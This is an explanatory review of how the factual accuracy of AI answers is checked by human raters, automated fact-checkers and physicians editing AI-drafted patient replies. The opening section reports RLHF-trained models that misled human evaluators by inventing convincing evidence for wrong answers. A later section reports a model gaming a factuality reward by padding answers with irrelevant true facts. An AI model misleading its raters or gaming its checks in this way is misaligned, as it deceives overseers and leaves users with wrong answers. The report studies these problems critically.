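| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
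|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators' catch rate fell from 59% to 35%. They used the full three minutes both times, so they had not put in less effort. After training, the reading models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote.

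Later work has cast doubt on the cause. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage, so their scores could reflect how convincing an argument sounded but not whether it was correct. The language model received only the beginning of the passage, which in 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained models chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

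The researchers then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both programs the full passage. They also used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed close to 50%. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, accuracy barely rose above chance, so access to the full text accounted for most of the improvement.

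Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They said many companies cut long texts during training, and the team had withheld the passage to imitate people who have no time to check long sources. That is a fair description of much rating work, but the original paper had presented its setup as standard practice without mentioning these restrictions.

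The critics reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so its finding about raters stands. People given three minutes and a long passage approved about two thirds of the wrong answers that came with a persuasive argument. The experiment is much weaker evidence that ordinary training produces such answers. It suggests instead that training favors persuasion over accuracy when the reward model cannot check the facts.

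### Edits as training data

An edit gives the developer more information than a preference, because a preference shows which answer is better but not which sentence is wrong. In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers marked the factual errors in summaries, explained them and wrote corrected versions. They found errors in 71% of 2,561 summaries. Their agreement on whether a summary contained a factual error was only moderate, at 0.53 on a scale that, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance.

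The chipmaker NVIDIA collected edits on a larger scale for *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), with more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries. Three to five people commented on each answer, and other annotators revised it to follow the comments, producing 14,461 edited answers. NVIDIA left out answers that most annotators found perfect and those so poor that they needed rewriting from scratch.

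The developers trained one model to write comments and another to edit answers based on those comments. At first the editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the comments named clear faults. Wang and colleagues suspect this happened because human editors keep most of the original wording, so a model that copies everything already matches most of the edited text. The problem is probably worse for factual corrections, which may change only one word in a thousand.

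The developers stopped the editing model from copying answers unchanged by training it on preferences between edits. In 3,274 cases they had both a good edit and a bad one, in which the annotator had ignored the comments and changed whatever seemed wrong. Bad edits tended to shorten the answer, probably because deleting is easier than writing. The developers trained a reward model to score the good edit above both the bad edit and an unchanged copy, then used that reward to train the editing model further.

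In a small human test with 44 usable questions, raters preferred the edited answer 16 times and the original 7 times, and rated the two about equal on the rest. Better factual accuracy was one of the main reasons they gave, but the test did not count errors.

HelpSteer3 may also leave out some factual corrections because of how it filters comments. Wang and colleagues kept only the three comments whose helpfulness ratings agreed most, because they found that outliers were usually mistaken. But if only one annotator notices a wrong date, that annotator's rating may be an outlier, and the editor would then never see the comment.

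### Automated fact-checkers as the reward

In 2025 and 2026, researchers increasingly used programs instead of people to judge accuracy. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a paper from Meta, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used VeriScore, an automated fact-checker that splits an answer into claims and searches Google for evidence. They cut the checking time per answer from two minutes to less than five seconds. Their training required four answers to each of about 3,900 questions. Human checking, at the $4 per answer they cite, would have cost about $63,000 and delayed training at every step.

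A reward based only on the share of supported claims has an obvious loophole, because a model can raise its score by saying less. Chen and colleagues therefore combined three terms:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that the checker finds supported. B is 1 if another language model judges the answer better than one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and overall quality count. On the first term alone, an answer with nine correct claims out of nine scores 0.90 and one with 45 out of 50 scores 0.88, so the shorter answer scores higher despite having a fifth as many correct facts.

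Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with several versions of this reward. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer better than the original model's.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Support only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
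| Support and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

The model version with the best factuality scores had the worst win rate, because it padded its answers with true statements that had little to do with the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment called him an immigration attorney and then recited correct facts about immigration law. Adding a reward for answer quality largely fixed this. When both support and quality were rewarded, unsupported claims per answer fell from 22.1 to 10.8.

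*Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its method with two other versions of the reward, one based on VeriScore and one that passes or fails the whole answer after checking it against retrieved documents. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids live searches by using a reward model for truthfulness and a checklist of facts, prepared in advance from what the original model already knows and can state correctly. This makes training cheaper, but the checklist cannot reward a true fact that the original model did not know.

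An automated checker is cheap to run and not subject to fatigue, but its mistakes affect training just as a rater's do. If the checker accepts a false claim because a website repeats it, the model is rewarded for making that claim. If it finds no evidence for a true but obscure claim, the model learns to leave that claim out. Different raters may make different mistakes, but a program tends to repeat the same one, which the model can learn to exploit.

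Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may have adapted to VeriScore's quirks. They used different language models in the checker for training and final evaluation, but the method was the same, and cost kept them from having people check the results. The rise from 45% to 68% is therefore a rise in what VeriScore accepts, and how much accuracy improved depends on how often VeriScore is right.

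## Checking answers claim by claim, by people and by machine

Like VeriScore, most automated fact-checkers split an answer into claims and search for evidence on each, much as a careful human checker does. These stages are standard enough that the toolkit in *OpenFactCheck* (Iqbal, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lets users combine the claim splitter from one checker with the search and the judge from others.

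### One answer, step by step

Suppose someone asks whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan, and a model replies: "Calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee, and treatment at the hospital may cost extra. To request one, call 119." The reply combines examples that Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) give in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. A checker that made no mistakes would produce this list:

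| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee. | Refuted |
| Hospital treatment after an ambulance ride in Japan may cost extra. | Supported |
| To request an ambulance in Japan, call 119. | Supported |

The checker has to split the first sentence because half of it is false and half is true. Models used to split sentences rather badly. For *FActScore* (2023), Min, Krishna and colleagues had InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split biographies into claims. Human editors divided the model's claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. Newer models are much better. In *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026), all three annotators approved more than 97% of what GPT-5 produced. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), only one of 410 machine-made claims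 misreported the answer it came from.

Splitting an answer into claims can distort its score even when the claims are faithful to the answer. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that SAFE, a checker from Google DeepMind, turned one remark about a museum into four claims: Longwood House is a place, it is a Napoleonic museum, it is one of the best, and it is one of the best in the world. The last claim implies the other three, so a single true remark counts four times. SAFE also extracted opinions and trivia, such as "3.2 is a number". Some sentences cannot usefully be split. The statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for later ones loses its point if the checker separates the impeachment from the precedent.

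Next, each claim has to make sense on its own. "To request one, call 119" needs "an ambulance" in place of "one", and it needs "in Japan" because the number is wrong in most countries. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which nobody can check without knowing which film.

Showing the checker the whole answer can backfire by making it more likely to label a claim as supported. When Niwa and colleagues gave LLM-jp-4, a small Japanese model, a claim and the passage that settled it, the model labeled 54% of claims as supported. When they added the question and full answer, it labeled 93% as supported, even though it had been instructed to judge only the claim. The share changed much less for two larger commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.

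The search can fail because the evidence is missing or because the program reads too little of it. SAFE reads the short snippets in Google's results rather than the pages themselves. Zhao and colleagues found that it rejected a true claim that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in many plays, because the snippets barely mentioned his stage work, which his Wikipedia page describes over several paragraphs. The evidence also has to be dated, because some answers change over time. Ambulance calls in Japan are free at present, for example, but a government could start charging for them. In Niwa and colleagues' test, 46% of the questions have answers that can change.

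A checker can have the right evidence and still misjudge it. One snippet about the film *City of God* listed "75 wins & 50 nominations" across all awards. SAFE treated the 50 as Academy Award nominations and rejected the correct figure of four. Accepting a false claim is more dangerous for a reader than rejecting a true one. One of Min and colleagues' programs accepted the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect.

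Search results often neither confirm nor contradict a claim. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against up to ten search results each. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted nine and were inconclusive for 135. VeriScore labels both of the last two groups "unsupported", so the evidence would contradict only about one in sixteen of its unsupported claims. In the training experiment that used VeriScore as the reward, many of the claims the model learned to avoid may therefore have been true.

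Finally, the checker adds up the verdicts. FActScore is the share of claims that a chosen source supports, averaged over all answers except those in which the model declined to reply. By this measure the ambulance answer gets 67%, although it is wrong about the one thing the person asked. OpenFactCheck is stricter. In a demonstration with one supported and one refuted claim, it reported a credibility of 50% and judged the whole text "False".

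VeriScore uses a formula from SAFE that also rewards detail:

score = 2PR/(P + R)

P is the share of claims that the evidence supports. R is the number of supported claims divided by a target K, capped at 1. With K = 20, an answer with nine supported claims out of ten scores 0.60, and one with 18 out of 24 scores 0.82. The formula therefore gives the answer with six unsupported claims a higher score than the answer with one. That may be reasonable for ranking models, but a person deciding whether to publish an answer needs to know which claims are wrong.

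### The people behind FActScore

Min and colleagues had InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based chatbot Perplexity write biographies of 183 people. They hired freelancers who listed fact-checking among their skills, gave them a two-hour qualification test and paid them $15 to $25 an hour. The fact-checkers compared each claim with English Wikipedia and marked it supported, unsupported or irrelevant. They found support for 42.5% of InstructGPT's claims, 58.3% of ChatGPT's and 71.5% of Perplexity's, with irrelevant claims included in the totals. Those rates are long out of date, and Zhao and colleagues, using a different checker, found support for between 90% and 95% of GPT-4o's claims, with lower rates for longer biographies.

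Checking cost $4 per answer, which covers 10 to 16 minutes of work at the freelancers' rates. An answer contained about 34 claims on average, so the freelancers had less than half a minute for each claim.

Two people checked each answer in a tenth of the material. They agreed on 96% of InstructGPT's claims, 90% of ChatGPT's and 88% of Perplexity's. About a fifth of their disagreements came from plain mistakes, but most of the others were debatable. For example, Wikipedia did not describe the actor Chadwick Boseman as a producer, but he had produced one music video. Some mistakes arose because a fact-checker looked only at the person's own page. Wikipedia's article on the newspaper *Românul*, for instance, names Zamfir Arbore as a staff member, but the article on Arbore does not mention the paper.

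Min and colleagues also built programs to estimate the score, and the best came within two percentage points of the human result. This is the error in the average, which can be small even if many individual verdicts are wrong. One program estimated Perplexity's score at 71.6%, almost exactly the human figure of 71.5%, yet its F1 score for finding the unsupported claims was only 51%. The average was still accurate because the program wrongly approved about as many claims as it wrongly rejected. A developer could use such a program to compare two models, but an editor could not use it to decide which sentence to delete.

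### SAFE and the claim that it beat people

Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). The program splits an answer into claims, rewrites each one so that it stands alone, and discards those it classifies as irrelevant to the question. It then runs five Google searches for each remaining claim and uses the top three results from each search to reach a verdict.

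The Decoder reports that SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of 16,011 claims. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right 76 times, the annotators 19 and neither five. SAFE cost $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for the annotators. It used GPT-3.5, which was already a weak model at the time. Wei and colleagues concluded that language models can rate facts at a "superhuman" level.

The AI researcher Gary Marcus suggested in VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker, and compared the label to calling 1985 chess software superhuman. The annotators were the freelancers from the FActScore study, who had fact-checking experience and had passed a test, so Marcus was somewhat unfair to them. But they worked quickly and used only Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the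 whole web.

These working conditions seem to have mattered more than carelessness. If the 100 cases are typical, the annotators were wrong in 81% of the disagreements, or about 23% of all claims. Two people who each made independent mistakes at that rate would agree on at most 65% of claims. The FActScore annotators agreed on 88% to 96%, so they must have made most of their mistakes on the same claims, as people do when they follow the same rule.

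One such rule, to use Wikipedia, may not explain all of the disagreement. When Min and colleagues checked 30 unsupported claims about little-known people against the whole web, they found support for only three. Under another rule, annotators marked a claim as irrelevant if it merely elaborated on an unsupported one. After rejecting the claim that the singer Ylona Garcia had appeared in a certain television show, they marked "it is a TV show" as irrelevant. A program that looked up the show would find that the claim was true. Between 8% and 15% of the labels in the study were "irrelevant", so this rule could account for a good part of the disagreement.

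Neither The Decoder nor VentureBeat says who judged the 100 sampled cases, which could affect the result considerably. Judges who searched the web would side with SAFE whenever the evidence was outside Wikipedia, even if the annotator had followed the instructions. If SAFE's developers were the judges, they might unintentionally favor it in borderline cases. With only 100 cases, the 76% could also be off by about eight points in either direction by chance.

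The comparison shows that an old, cheap model with a search engine can outperform people who have half a minute per claim and can consult only one encyclopedia. It leaves open how SAFE would compare with a professional fact-checker who had enough time and could use any source.

How well SAFE works beyond biographies is also uncertain, because its developers compared it with people only on FActScore's biographies, as Song and colleagues point out. They ran its splitting steps on five other texts and found that the relevance check discarded 11% of 211 claims, so any errors in those claims would go uncaught. More than half of the discarded claims were relevant. For a question about beautifully decorated castles, for example, SAFE discarded the construction dates of a castle that the answer recommended.

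### A program against people with the whole web

Zhao and colleagues ran a fairer comparison in 2025. They took 18 biographies written by GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model, containing 786 claims, and had three university students judge every claim with full access to the internet. They used the majority vote as the reference label and scored three programs against it, including their own, BAFE.

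| Checker | Agreement with the students' majority | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 69.97% | $0.021 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.48% | $0.493 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.31% | $0.067 | 7.2 minutes |

BAFE compares each claim with a Wikipedia page, much as FActScore's program does, and approves the claims that the page supports. It then runs one Google search for each remaining claim. The large gain over FActScore presumably comes from these searches, which suggests that the choice of source matters at least as much as the choice of model.

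However, BAFE never re-examines a claim that its first step approved, so the second look can only turn a rejection into an approval. The second look reduces false alarms but cannot increase the share of false claims caught, and it may decrease that share when a web page repeats an error. Zhao and colleagues report overall agreement, which does not show how many false claims BAFE caught.

The students agreed with one another more than either program agreed with them. All three gave the same verdict on 685 claims, and on the other 101, one student was outvoted by the other two. On average, a student therefore differed from the majority on about 34 claims, or 4%, while BAFE differed on 84 and SAFE on 122. This comparison slightly favors the students, since each one's vote counted toward the majority. Even so, these figures are no evidence that either program was more accurate than a student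 with the same access to the web.

BAFE's lead over SAFE is also less certain than the two decimal places suggest. The lead amounts to 38 claims, and because all 786 came from only 18 answers, a few difficult biographies could have produced much of it. The difference in price is more credible because SAFE sends five searches per claim and BAFE sends at most one. SAFE needed 28 minutes, longer than the FActScore freelancers took per answer, because it processed the claims one after another. A program can check many claims at once, though, if the user pays for the capacity.

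### Errors in the reference labels

All these percentages are accurate only if the reference labels are right. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) checked such labels on 1,749 statements from 14 existing test sets. Each statement came with a document and a human label for whether the document supported it.

Checking every label by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers used models to find labels that might be wrong. Four models judged each statement. When at least one model's verdict differed from the human label, three automated judges checked the reasoning behind that verdict for gaps and faulty steps. This left 344 cases with a plausible argument against the label. Two of the researchers then studied each case, spending about four minutes on it.

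They decided that the label was wrong in 117 cases and the model in 68. The remaining 159 were ambiguous. In one, a document about football mentioned "United" and the statement used "Red Devils", a nickname of Manchester United, so the right label depended on whether the reader was expected to know the nickname. In others, the document left out someone's full name or had 1000.3 where the statement had 1000.

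Some of SAFE's 76 wins may have been cases in which both verdicts were defensible. The judges in the SAFE study picked a winner in 95 of 100 disagreements between program and person. Seo and colleagues, who could call a case ambiguous, found a clear winner in only 54% of theirs. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Seo and colleagues drew their cases from different material and their selection favored models that argued well.

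Correcting the labels and dropping the ambiguous statements changed the ranking of the checkers. MiniCheck, a small model trained for the task, fell from second to fifth of nine, while OpenAI's much larger o1 rose from third to second. Together the wrong and ambiguous labels made up about 16% of the collection. Seo and colleagues warn against applying that figure to the original test sets, because they had already filtered out many vague statements and balanced the sample. They also examined only labels that a model disputed, so they would have missed any mistake that people and models shared.

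Harder material probably makes labels less accurate. In *DeepFact* (2026), specialists who checked claims in research reports from their own fields scored only 60.8% on hidden test claims with known answers.

### Claims that answer the question

Biographies of people with Wikipedia pages are convenient for testing, but wrong answers do more harm on some other subjects. Niwa and colleagues built their test, JSFactCheckBench, from 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. More than a quarter of the questions concerned medicine or health. Eleven models supplied 170 answers, which yielded 1,913 usable claims, or 11.3 per answer.

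Three professional annotators judged every claim as of a stated date. A program had already collected up to ten web pages for each claim from 1,397 approved sites, including those of government bodies, newspapers and listed companies. The researchers excluded two fact-checking sites because their articles might reveal the verdict. The annotators found 49% of the claims supported and 13% refuted. They could not settle 29%, although the program had found pages for nearly all of them. The remaining 9% were opinions or other statements that nobody could check.

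If one annotator found a passage that supported or refuted a claim and two found nothing, Niwa and colleagues labeled the claim according to that passage. Zhao and colleagues used a majority vote, so two students who missed the evidence would have outvoted the one who found it. Niwa's rule seems better for factual claims, provided that someone checks the passage. Two more annotators did so for 50 claims, and their verdicts matched the original label on 94%.

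The annotators also marked each claim's role in the answer. "Calling an ambulance normally incurs a fee" directly answers the question, while "treatment at the hospital may cost extra" is supplementary. Only a quarter of the claims answered the question. The researchers then gave six models each claim with the text of the relevant web page and asked for a verdict.

| Model | Accuracy on claims that answer the question | Accuracy on supplementary claims |
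|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 56.3% | 68.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 64.8% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 69.7% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 74.7% |
| LLM-jp-4 | 71.0% | 74.6% |

All six models were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary claims, but the difference was statistically significant only for Llama-3.1-Swallow, Mistral-Nemo-Ja and Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 had the best overall accuracy but came fourth on the direct answers. Both groups had nearly the same mix of supported and refuted claims, so the mix does not explain the gap. A more likely reason is that the questions came from rumors, so the direct answer is the disputed point, while the supplementary claims tend to be ordinary background.

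Accuracy of around 75% with the relevant page provided is well below BAFE's 89% on biographies. Part of the difference comes from the extra label available to the models here, "not enough information". The rest suggests that results from biographies are a poor guide to how a checker will handle medical rumors. None of these six models is among the strongest of late 2026, and better ones may narrow the gap.

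### The price of checking one answer

The Japanese annotation cost $2.50 per judgment, or $7.50 per claim, since three people judged each one. The average answer had 11.3 claims, so checking it cost about $85 and took about 100 minutes of work in total. Zhao and colleagues paid $0.49 per answer to run SAFE and less than $0.07 to run BAFE. Their answers had about 44 claims each, so the table gives every price for an answer with 11.3 claims.

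| Who checks | Cost per claim | Cost for 11.3 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Three annotators, Japanese web pages | $7.50 | $85 |
| One annotator, Japanese web pages | $2.50 | $28 |
| One freelancer, FActScore, Wikipedia | about $0.12 | about $1.30 |
| SAFE, as run by Zhao and colleagues | about $0.011 | about $0.13 |
| BAFE | about $0.0015 | about $0.02 |

On these figures, three annotators cost roughly 650 times as much as SAFE and 5,000 times as much as BAFE. These ratios depend as much on the human work as on the programs. The FActScore freelancer costs only about ten times as much as SAFE, and the two human prices for a single judgment differ by a factor of about 20.

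Annotators on the Japanese project had about three minutes per claim, compared with half a minute for the biographies, and they also recorded each claim's importance and the passage behind each verdict. The project paid a professional firm about $50 per hour of annotation, whereas FActScore's freelancers earned at most $25 an hour. The claims were also harder, and nobody has reported running SAFE or BAFE on them, so it would be wrong to assume that a check costing two cents gives the same verdicts as one costing $85.

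Niwa and colleagues paid for three opinions because they needed labels reliable enough to score other checkers. An editor checking one answer before publication could hire one annotator for $28. If programs are weakest on the claims that answer the question, the editor could also have people check only those. An average answer has about 2.8 such claims, so one annotator would cost about $7 and three about $21, and a program could check the rest for a few cents. Alternatively, people could check the claims to which the program gives its lowest confidence scores. These scores are fairly reliable for the checker in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025).

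## Physicians who edit AI drafts of messages to patients

Physicians usually have a minute or two to write a whole reply to a patient, less than the three minutes or so that the annotators who checked Japanese rumors had for each claim. But physicians know the subject and can open the patient's record. They also have more messages to answer than before. American patients wrote an average of 2.5 each in 2025, up from 0.99 in 2020, according to AONL's *Patient portal messages climb, altering care delivery*, a nursing organization's summary of a national study.

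### From the patient's message to the reply

Patients send these messages through a portal, a secure website connected to their medical record. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes how drafting worked at Stanford in 2023. When a message arrived, software from Epic Systems, which makes the hospital's record system, used GPT-3.5 to categorize it as general questions, test results, medications or paperwork. GPT-4 then wrote a reply from the message, the note on the patient's last visit and details such as age and allergies. The clinician saw the message and the draft together and clicked "start with draft" or "start blank reply". The software skipped messages that had attachments, were not in English or came from someone writing on the patient's behalf.

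The University of California San Diego tested the same kind of system. By default, the software added a line to the reply stating that it had generated part of the message and that the named doctor had reviewed and edited it. Because the line was added by default, it is not evidence that the doctor checked the message carefully. Review can have legal weight, however, because California's AI disclosure rule exempts messages that a licensed clinician has reviewed.

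*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) prints some of the San Diego drafts beside the replies that physicians sent. For a patient with a sore elbow, the draft suggested that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The physician wrote instead that an X-ray was unlikely to show much unless there had been a fall or an impact, and asked the patient to come in for an examination first. The reply had 59 words, compared with 103 in the draft.

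Another patient reported that the pharmacy had a 1.75 mg dose of a drug in stock. The draft offered to write a new prescription for that dose and recommended an appointment to discuss the change. The physician kept the draft's pleasantries but replaced the offer with a warning that the dose was fairly high and could not be split. The draft also promised that the physician would review the patient's records to see whether more lab tests were needed. The physician had already done so and wrote that none were. The promise would have become false if the physician had sent it and then forgotten about it, though a fact-checker could not have called it false beforehand.

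### How many errors physicians catch

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 test in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages with AI drafts to edit and "send". Four of the drafts contained planted errors, either false statements or omissions that could harm the patient.

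For each of the four errors, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians overlooked the error or did not fix it properly. Only one physician fixed all four. On average, the physicians missed 66.6% of the erroneous drafts, so they caught about a third, the same share as in the illustration with 1,000 claims.

For each erroneous draft, seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent it without any edits, so at least four others must have edited it but left the error in. A hospital that took edits as a sign of careful review would have been wrong about those messages.

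Of the 20 physicians, 19 called the drafts helpful, 18 trustworthy, 15 safe to use and 14 accurate. Only one physician fixed every error, so at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had left at least one error uncorrected.

The catch rate comes from only 20 physicians in one hospital system and four errors. Even if the 80 chances to catch an error had been independent, which they were not, chance alone could move the rate by about ten percentage points in either direction. Four other errors might have given a quite different result. The physicians also did not know the patients and could not harm anyone, which may have made them less careful than they are at work. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts contained errors. If errors are much rarer in practice, physicians may catch an even smaller share of them.

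The physicians' catch rate is well below that of Dutch translators, who fixed 62.5% of critical errors without help. This may be partly because physicians have no source text that would reveal a missing warning.

### How often the drafts are wrong

In a 2024 study from Mass General Brigham, six radiation oncologists judged GPT-4's draft replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients with simulated medical records. They considered 58.3% of the drafts acceptable as written and 7.1% risky if nobody edited them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes the risk in those drafts as severe harm or death. GPT-4 is now an old model, and its error rate is weak evidence about current ones.

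The study also compared replies the oncologists wrote alone with replies they wrote from a draft. GPT-4's drafts contained more explanation and less often included instructions to take direct action. When the oncologists started from drafts, their replies were longer and more alike. A draft may therefore influence a physician's advice as well as the wording, even if every statement in the draft is true.

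In a more recent comparison from the Mayo Clinic, *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate three draft replies to each of 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. One draft came from Epic's built-in tool. The other two came from systems run by the clinic, in which one model searched the patient's records for relevant information and a second, either GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the reply.

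| System | Mean quality (out of 5) | Drafts judged to need no editing |
|---|---|---|
| Epic | 2.95 | about 28% |
| Mayo with GPT-4.1 | 4.27 | about 70% |
| Mayo with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.39 | about 70% |

Access to the records probably explains part of the difference. Epic's drafts became much less complete as the messages got harder, while the other drafts stayed about as complete. The researchers excluded messages that depended on an earlier conversation or an attached document, so the 70% applies to questions that the models had the information to answer.

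That figure also depends on the clinicians' judgment. They could open the patients' records, but if they overlooked errors as often as Biro's physicians did, some of the drafts they would have left unchanged were wrong. The clinicians agreed fairly well on empathy, with a kappa of 0.61, but poorly on correctness, with a kappa of 0.25. Cao and colleagues did not measure editing time or establish that the drafts were safe, and they point out that a clinician may still have to verify a draft that needs no changes.

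They also ran a program that estimates the probability that a reply contradicts the patient's message. The average was 20% for the clinicians' own replies and 1% to 3% for the AI drafts. Nobody confirmed these contradictions by hand. If they are real, the most likely explanation is that clinicians tell patients they are mistaken more often than the models do.

### Use and time in practice

At Stanford, 162 clinicians had access to AI drafts for five weeks. They started from the draft in 20% of the replies for which one was available. Primary care pharmacists did so in 44% of such replies, compared with 15% for primary care physicians and similar practitioners.

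The average time per reply rose by 11.8 seconds from more than four minutes in the five weeks before, but the increase was not statistically significant. An average saving of more than about six seconds is unlikely, given how much the change varied between clinicians. But clinicians used only a fifth of the drafts, so a saving of half a minute on each draft they used would still fit these data.

The clinicians' average mental workload score fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and their exhaustion score fell from 1.95 to 1.62 out of 4. They had expected the drafts to save time and still thought so afterward. However, Garcia and colleagues had no control group, and only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed both surveys, possibly because those who liked the drafts were more willing to answer. Drafts could also make the work less tiring without making it faster, for example because clinicians don't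 have to start each reply from scratch.

The San Diego pilot had a stronger design. Tai-Seale and colleagues randomly assigned 52 volunteers to receive drafts immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with 70 physicians who received none. With drafts, physicians spent 21.8% longer reading before they began a reply. In the group that started immediately, the median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds. Writing time fell by 5.9%, which was not significant, and replies became 17.9% longer. The longer replies are a benefit if the additional text is useful and correct.

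Results were somewhat more favorable at a large health system in New York. Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, used its logs to study how 75 staff members handled messages between October 2023 and August 2024. Staff used 19.4% of the drafts when they replied, and the share rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved its prompts. Replies that started from a draft took about 20 seconds (6.76%) less, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. But staff chose when to use a draft, and they may have done so mainly for simple messages, which are quicker to answer even without one.

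The software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that nobody answered. Mandal and colleagues estimate that reading a draft adds 135% to the time spent reading the patient's message. For every 100 messages, staff replied to about 20 and used a draft for about four. Using those four drafts would have saved them 80 seconds in total. If reading a message takes 25 seconds, as it did in San Diego, reading the draft as well takes another 34. Staff who read three of the 96 unused drafts would therefore lose all the time they had saved. A system that drafted replies only to messages that usually get one would avoid most of this wasted time.

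Hu and colleagues describe similar experiences at two other hospitals. At one, clinicians used 12% of more than 21,000 drafts. At the other, use rose from 17.5% to 35.8% after nurses joined, but clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of drafted replies and finds the same combination of low use, frequent editing and inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

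In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a 2026 survey of healthcare professionals, respondents who used AI for clinical documentation estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. Yet their documentation burden was not significantly different from that of comparable respondents who did not use AI. This result does not rule out a modest benefit. Checking and editing may have taken up part of the time saved on drafting.

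Low use of drafts limits the harm from bad ones as well as the benefit from good ones. Suppose 7% of drafts are risky, clinicians use 20% of drafts, and they miss two thirds of the errors. About nine in 1,000 replies to patients would then contain a risky error from a draft. If a better model halved the share of risky drafts but clinicians came to use 60% of drafts, the figure would rise to 14 in 1,000. The calculation assumes that clinicians are as likely to use a bad draft as a good one, which is probably too pessimistic. It also leaves out clinicians' own errors in replies they write themselves.

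### Predicting how much a clinician would edit

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth (2026) looked for a way to estimate editing work without asking clinicians to edit anything. They collected 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at a rural health system, set aside 144,000 to train models, and drew on the rest for 700 test messages. They partly invented 100 of the test messages so that they could publish them. For each test message, they had a reply that a clinician had written without working from one of the models' drafts.

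To score a draft, a program splits the clinician's reply into sentences, and a small language model looks for the same content in the draft. Content that appears in both is a match (M). A sentence that appears only in the clinician's reply is an addition (A), because the clinician would have to write it. Whatever is left in the draft is a deletion (D). The score is an F1 score:

score = 2M/(2M + A + D)

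If the clinician's reply has four sentences, the draft has ten, and two sentences in one match two in the other, then M is 2, A is 2 and D is 8. The score is 4/14, or 29%. The language model that does the matching agreed with human annotators 96% of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 26%, when its prompt described eight themes of a good reply, such as empathy, questions about symptoms and plans in case the patient gets worse. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret this as a 26% reduction in editing, but the formula compares editing the draft with deleting all of it and writing the whole reply. In the example, that would take 14 steps, and editing takes ten. A clinician who clicks "start blank reply" only has to write four sentences, while editing the draft requires writing two sentences and making eight deletions.

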